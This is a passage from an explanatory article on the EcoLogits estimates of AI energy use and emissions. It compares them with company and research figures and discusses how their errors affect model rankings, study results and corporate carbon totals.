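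The criticism applies well to the 2025 version of EcoLogits, and its maintainers had said much the same about their own benchmark. It is less clear whether it applies to the current version, whose formulas give 0.5 Wh for a 200-billion-parameter model and a 300-token reply, which is inside Microsoft's range. Both estimates rest on assumptions about how busy the servers are, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. Microsoft, like Google, also sells AI services and has an interest in a low figure.

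Mistral's life cycle study suggests the opposite. It attributes 1.14 gCO2eq to a 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant. Its headline figure of 20,400 tonnes covers training Mistral Large 2 and 18 months of use, so it isn't comparable with an EcoLogits estimate. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the French company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the results. Resilio also sponsors EcoLogits.

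Lucks reported in 2025 that Mistral's values fell within the range given by the EcoLogits Calculator. That agreement supported the method then in use, which the team soon revised because it overestimated impacts. Mistral Large 2 is an open model, so its size is known to be 123 billion parameters. With a batch of 64, a PUE of 1.2 and the world average electricity mix, the current formulas give about 0.19 gCO2eq for 400 tokens, including manufacturing, which is a sixth of Mistral's own figure.

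Mistral may run its servers with fewer simultaneous requests than EcoLogits assumes. If so, a batch size suited to the largest providers would make the estimate too low for a smaller one. The estimate would also be too low if Mistral's study counts equipment that EcoLogits leaves out.

The figures differ in what they count as well as in how their makers obtained them:

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Method |
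|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt to Gemini | Company's production data |
| Microsoft researchers | 0.34 Wh | Median query, models above 200 billion parameters | Calculation from server throughput |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | Typical GPT-4o query | Calculation from guessed size |
| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 and 1.788 Wh | Short and long GPT-4o prompts | Response times combined with hardware assumptions |
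| Mistral | 1.14 gCO2eq | 400-token reply from its assistant | Life cycle assessment |

Mistral's figure can't be ranked against the others without knowing how much electricity it represents. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, they would represent 2.4 Wh at the world average carbon intensity and 6.6 Wh on the Danish grid. Some of the emissions come from making the hardware, so both numbers are too high by an unknown amount.

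## Who uses the estimates, and how

French government services, an American college and several research groups use EcoLogits estimates. Some only need to know which of two models uses less energy, while others want an amount of energy or carbon to add to a total. An error that is harmless for one of these purposes can be serious for the other.

### Public services in France

OpenGateLLM, the French state's gateway to language models, adds minimum and maximum estimates of energy use and emissions to each reply. It also stores the footprint with its usage records, so the impact of many requests can be added up.

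The gateway's operator enters each model's total parameters, active parameters and hosting zone in a configuration file. The sample file lists OpenAI's closed GPT-4o mini with 35 billion parameters, all active. Because the operator enters a single size, the range in the reply can't account for uncertainty about it. In the sample reply, the maximum is only 18% above the minimum.

If the operator leaves out a model's active parameter count, the gateway assumes that all its parameters are active. For GLM 4.5, an open model that uses 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters for each token, this would make the estimate about three to four times too high under the current formulas. If the total count is missing, the gateway returns zero for both energy and emissions, so any sum over the stored records is too low.

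The government also runs compar:IA, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the EcoLogits method, according to its *From votes to a leaderboard*. Its ranking of 16 June 2026 covers 112 models. The site shows energy estimates for the 76 open models, which range from 0.08 to 9.1 Wh per 1,000 tokens. It marks the energy use of the 36 proprietary models as "N/A" and leaves them off its graph of popularity against energy until their makers publish the necessary information.

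This policy avoids guessing model sizes but leaves eight of the ten most popular models without a figure. Visitors can compare the energy use of open models with each other but not with that of popular closed models.

With a batch size of 64 and a PUE of 1.2, the corrected versions of Haverford's formulas give 0.658 Wh per 1,000 tokens for a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 1.892 Wh for GLM 4.5. These are exactly the values compar:IA lists. The formulas as Haverford prints them would give different values.

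Rounding the number of GPUs visibly affects the ranking. An Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters is listed at 0.083 Wh, and another with 35 billion is listed at twice that, 0.166 Wh, because it is just too big for a single GPU.

According to the text beside the graph, the dense Llama 3 405B uses ten times as much energy as GLM 4.5, but the table lists 9.134 Wh for Llama and 1.892 Wh for GLM, a ratio of 4.8. The text may date from an earlier version of the method.

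Others describe the site less cautiously than it describes itself. The site calls its figures estimates, but Cnam's *Compar :IA pour discuter avec deux modèles d'IA et croiser leurs réponses* (2025), a handout from a French public college, tells beginners that they can "measure" the ecological footprint of their requests.

### A browser extension for ChatGPT and Google

Haverford College's Chrome extension shows a footprint for ChatGPT and for Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The college takes the energy method and model sizes from EcoLogits but supplies its own location data. It uses the electricity mix of each US state and Canadian province, and national figures for more than 200 other countries and territories. Unlike EcoLogits, the extension leaves out emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

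To estimate water use, Haverford adds what data centers consume on site to what power plants consume. Microsoft's regional values for on-site use range from 0.03 to 0.34 liters per kilowatt-hour. Google publishes only an average of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour across all its sites.

The college warns that its regional values for PUE and water are uncertain. Detailed location data improve the conversion from energy to carbon, but they can't correct an energy figure based on a wrong guess at the model's size.

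Haverford may not have come across EcoLogits independently. CodeCarbon's *mlco2 open-source ecosystem* lists the college as a historical research partner.

### Choosing between models

*MÖVE*, from Germany's federal printing company, the Bundesdruckerei, compares 39 models on summarizing documents, answering questions and extracting topics, all in German. It uses EcoLogits so that the estimates for open and closed models come from the same method. Estimated energy per request, averaged over the three tasks, ranges from 0.647 Wh for the small German model Teuken 7B to 40.6 Wh for DeepSeek R1.

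The benchmark converts energy (E, in watt-hours) into a sustainability score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + log10(1 + E))

The logarithm shrinks the 63-fold range in energy to scores between 0.82 and 0.38. This makes large errors look smaller but doesn't change the order of the models. GPT-4o mini, whose size EcoLogits had to guess, ranks eighth for energy at 1.128 Wh. If the true value were three times as high, the model would fall into the bottom half. *MÖVE* therefore advises caution with its figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

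These estimates probably come from an older version of EcoLogits. The lowest figure for topic extraction, which calls for a list of about five keywords, is 0.068 Wh, for Google's Gemma2 2B. At the 0.083 Wh per 1,000 tokens that compar:IA shows for a model of similar size, 0.068 Wh would be enough to generate about 800 tokens, far more than five keywords need.

If so, the benchmark compared measurements with the older formulas, which did not allow for large batches, and the good agreement is weak evidence for the current ones. The comparison covered 31 runs of four open models. Measured energy ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 times the estimate, with a median of 1.03 times on A100 chips, which EcoLogits assumes, and 0.63 times on T4 chips, which use less power.

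The three largest underestimates came from topic extraction on documents of about 19,000 words, for which the models wrote only about 42 tokens. Leaving out the energy for reading also affects comparisons between models. All the models read the same documents, but some wrote lists 20 to 60 times longer than expected, so counting the reading would narrow the gap between concise and wordy models of similar size.

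Safaei and colleagues used EcoLogits 0.11.0 to compare models for therapy chatbots. They combined its estimates per million output tokens with safety scores from K-Bench, which tests how models respond to simulated patients at risk of harm. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 96.02, and an estimated energy use of 6.44 kWh. That is about 60 times the 0.11 kWh estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 93.41.

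They also found that more reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, did not consistently improve safety. Their data can't show how much that reasoning added to the environmental footprint, because each estimate is for a million tokens and a model gets the same figure however much it reasons.

*MÖVE* counted the tokens each model wrote. Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model, used 14.3 times as much energy per request as Gemma2 2B, even though EcoLogits gives models this small almost the same value per 1,000 tokens. A per-token ranking can therefore place a model near the top even if it uses a lot of energy per request.

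### Models without an estimate

The therapy study began with 28 models and dropped 15 because EcoLogits did not support them. The excluded models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Safaei and colleagues left them out rather than estimate from incomplete information, so their finding about the trade-off between safety and energy applies only to the remaining 13 models.

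For a closed model such as Claude Fable 5, the alternative would also have been a guess. Llama 4 Maverick, however, is an open model with 400 billion parameters, and compar:IA lists it at 1.6 Wh per 1,000 tokens. EcoLogits lets users add their own models, so a study can fill such gaps if it states the values it entered.

*Climate Finance Bench* (Mankour, Chafai and colleagues, 2025), a test of question answering on companies' climate reports, has a similar gap. It includes no emissions estimates for Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 because the researchers used both through Nebius, a hosting company whose energy data they did not have. Both models are open, so the EcoLogits formulas could have provided rough estimates from their published sizes.

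### Estimating the footprint of research

Mankour and colleagues asked 330 questions about 33 reports. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they used EcoLogits' maximum estimates, 7.18 and 8.15 gCO2eq per question, as cautious upper bounds. They don't give the EcoLogits version, but the paper dates from May 2025, before the EcoLogits team revised the method. For smaller models on a cloud GPU, they used CodeCarbon and a fixed power rating for the chip. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was 2.79 g, or 0.70 g with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The estimate for the whole project was 13.29 kg, plus or minus 5.62 kg.

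Taking the maximum makes sense for a total that should not be too low. It is less suitable for comparing models, because the closed models get the top of a range and the open ones a central value. The margins are also easy to misread. Mankour and colleagues calculated the 4.00 g margin for GPT-4o from the variation between questions, so it doesn't measure how far EcoLogits is from the true value.

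The comparison also depends on the version of EcoLogits. Under the current formulas, with GPT-4o at 200 to 400 billion parameters and the world average electricity mix, an answer of 512 tokens, the longest allowed, would cause about 0.4 to 1.3 g. In the paper's worked example, Llama 3.1 8B caused about 1.5 g per question, so GPT-4o would now look cleaner. But each question came with 12 excerpts of up to 2,048 tokens. Llama's figure is based on the GPU's running time, which includes reading the excerpts, while the EcoLogits estimate for GPT-4o leaves that out. If reading a token takes a tenth as much energy as writing one, GPT-4o's figure rises to between 2 and 8 g, and Llama looks cleaner again.

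Moghaddam and colleagues studied how much AI use contributes to the footprint of an academic conference, using ICSA 2025, a software architecture conference in Odense, Denmark. They identified generative AI use in 26 of its 108 papers through keywords, a detector of AI-written text and their own reading. When a paper gave no details, they estimated how the researchers might have used AI, so the number of tokens is partly a guess too.

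They used an unspecified version of EcoLogits to estimate 17.8 kWh and 8.7 kg of CO2 equivalent for the 26 papers. The conference itself caused about 183 tonnes, 94% of it from travel. Even if the AI estimate were 100 times too low, the true figure would be under one tonne, so their conclusion that travel matters far more is safe. They put the uncertainty of the total footprint at about 20%, which may be reasonable for a total that is mostly travel but is much too narrow for the AI part.

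### Ranking and accounting

CodeCarbon recommends EcoLogits both for comparing models by environmental impact per request and for reporting a company's AI use to stakeholders. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect how the models compare, but it makes the company's reported total wrong by that factor.

| Error | Effect on a ranking of models | Effect on a total |
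|---|---|---|
| Batch size wrong for all providers | Mostly cancels out | Can be large |
| Size of one closed model wrong | Can reverse the order | Depends on how much the company uses that model |
| GPUs rounded up to a power of two | Separates similar models | Up to about double for the models affected |
| Prompt tokens left out | Exaggerates the gap between concise and wordy models | Total too low |
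| Wrong electricity mix | None for energy, but can reverse an order by emissions | Emissions wrong in proportion |
| Models without an estimate | Missing from the list | Total too low |

Two closed models can be ranked reliably only when their estimates are far apart. If one estimate could be three times too high and the other three times too low, the higher must be more than nine times the lower. The estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ 60-fold, which is enough. Two other models in the therapy study have estimates of 1.98 and 4.59 kWh per million tokens, so their true order could easily be the reverse.

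When a company buys AI as a service, the emissions usually belong in Scope 3, the part of its carbon accounts that covers suppliers and customers. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, note that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for such accounts, has no specific guidance for AI. They consider EcoLogits and similar tools suitable for policy-scale estimates and high-level comparisons, but warn of large errors.

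Adding up more requests doesn't make the total more reliable, because every estimate relies on the same guess about the model's size. If a company receives ten million replies of 400 tokens from Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated energy use is about 20,000 kWh with the model size in the EcoLogits catalogue, but about 10,000 kWh with a size about a fifth smaller. At the world average electricity mix, the company would report either 9.5 or 4.8 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

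A new version of the library can also create a false trend. A company that used the 2025 method one year and the current method the next could report a steep fall in emissions without having changed anything. To avoid this, it can record each request's model name, token counts and response time, then recalculate all years with the same version.
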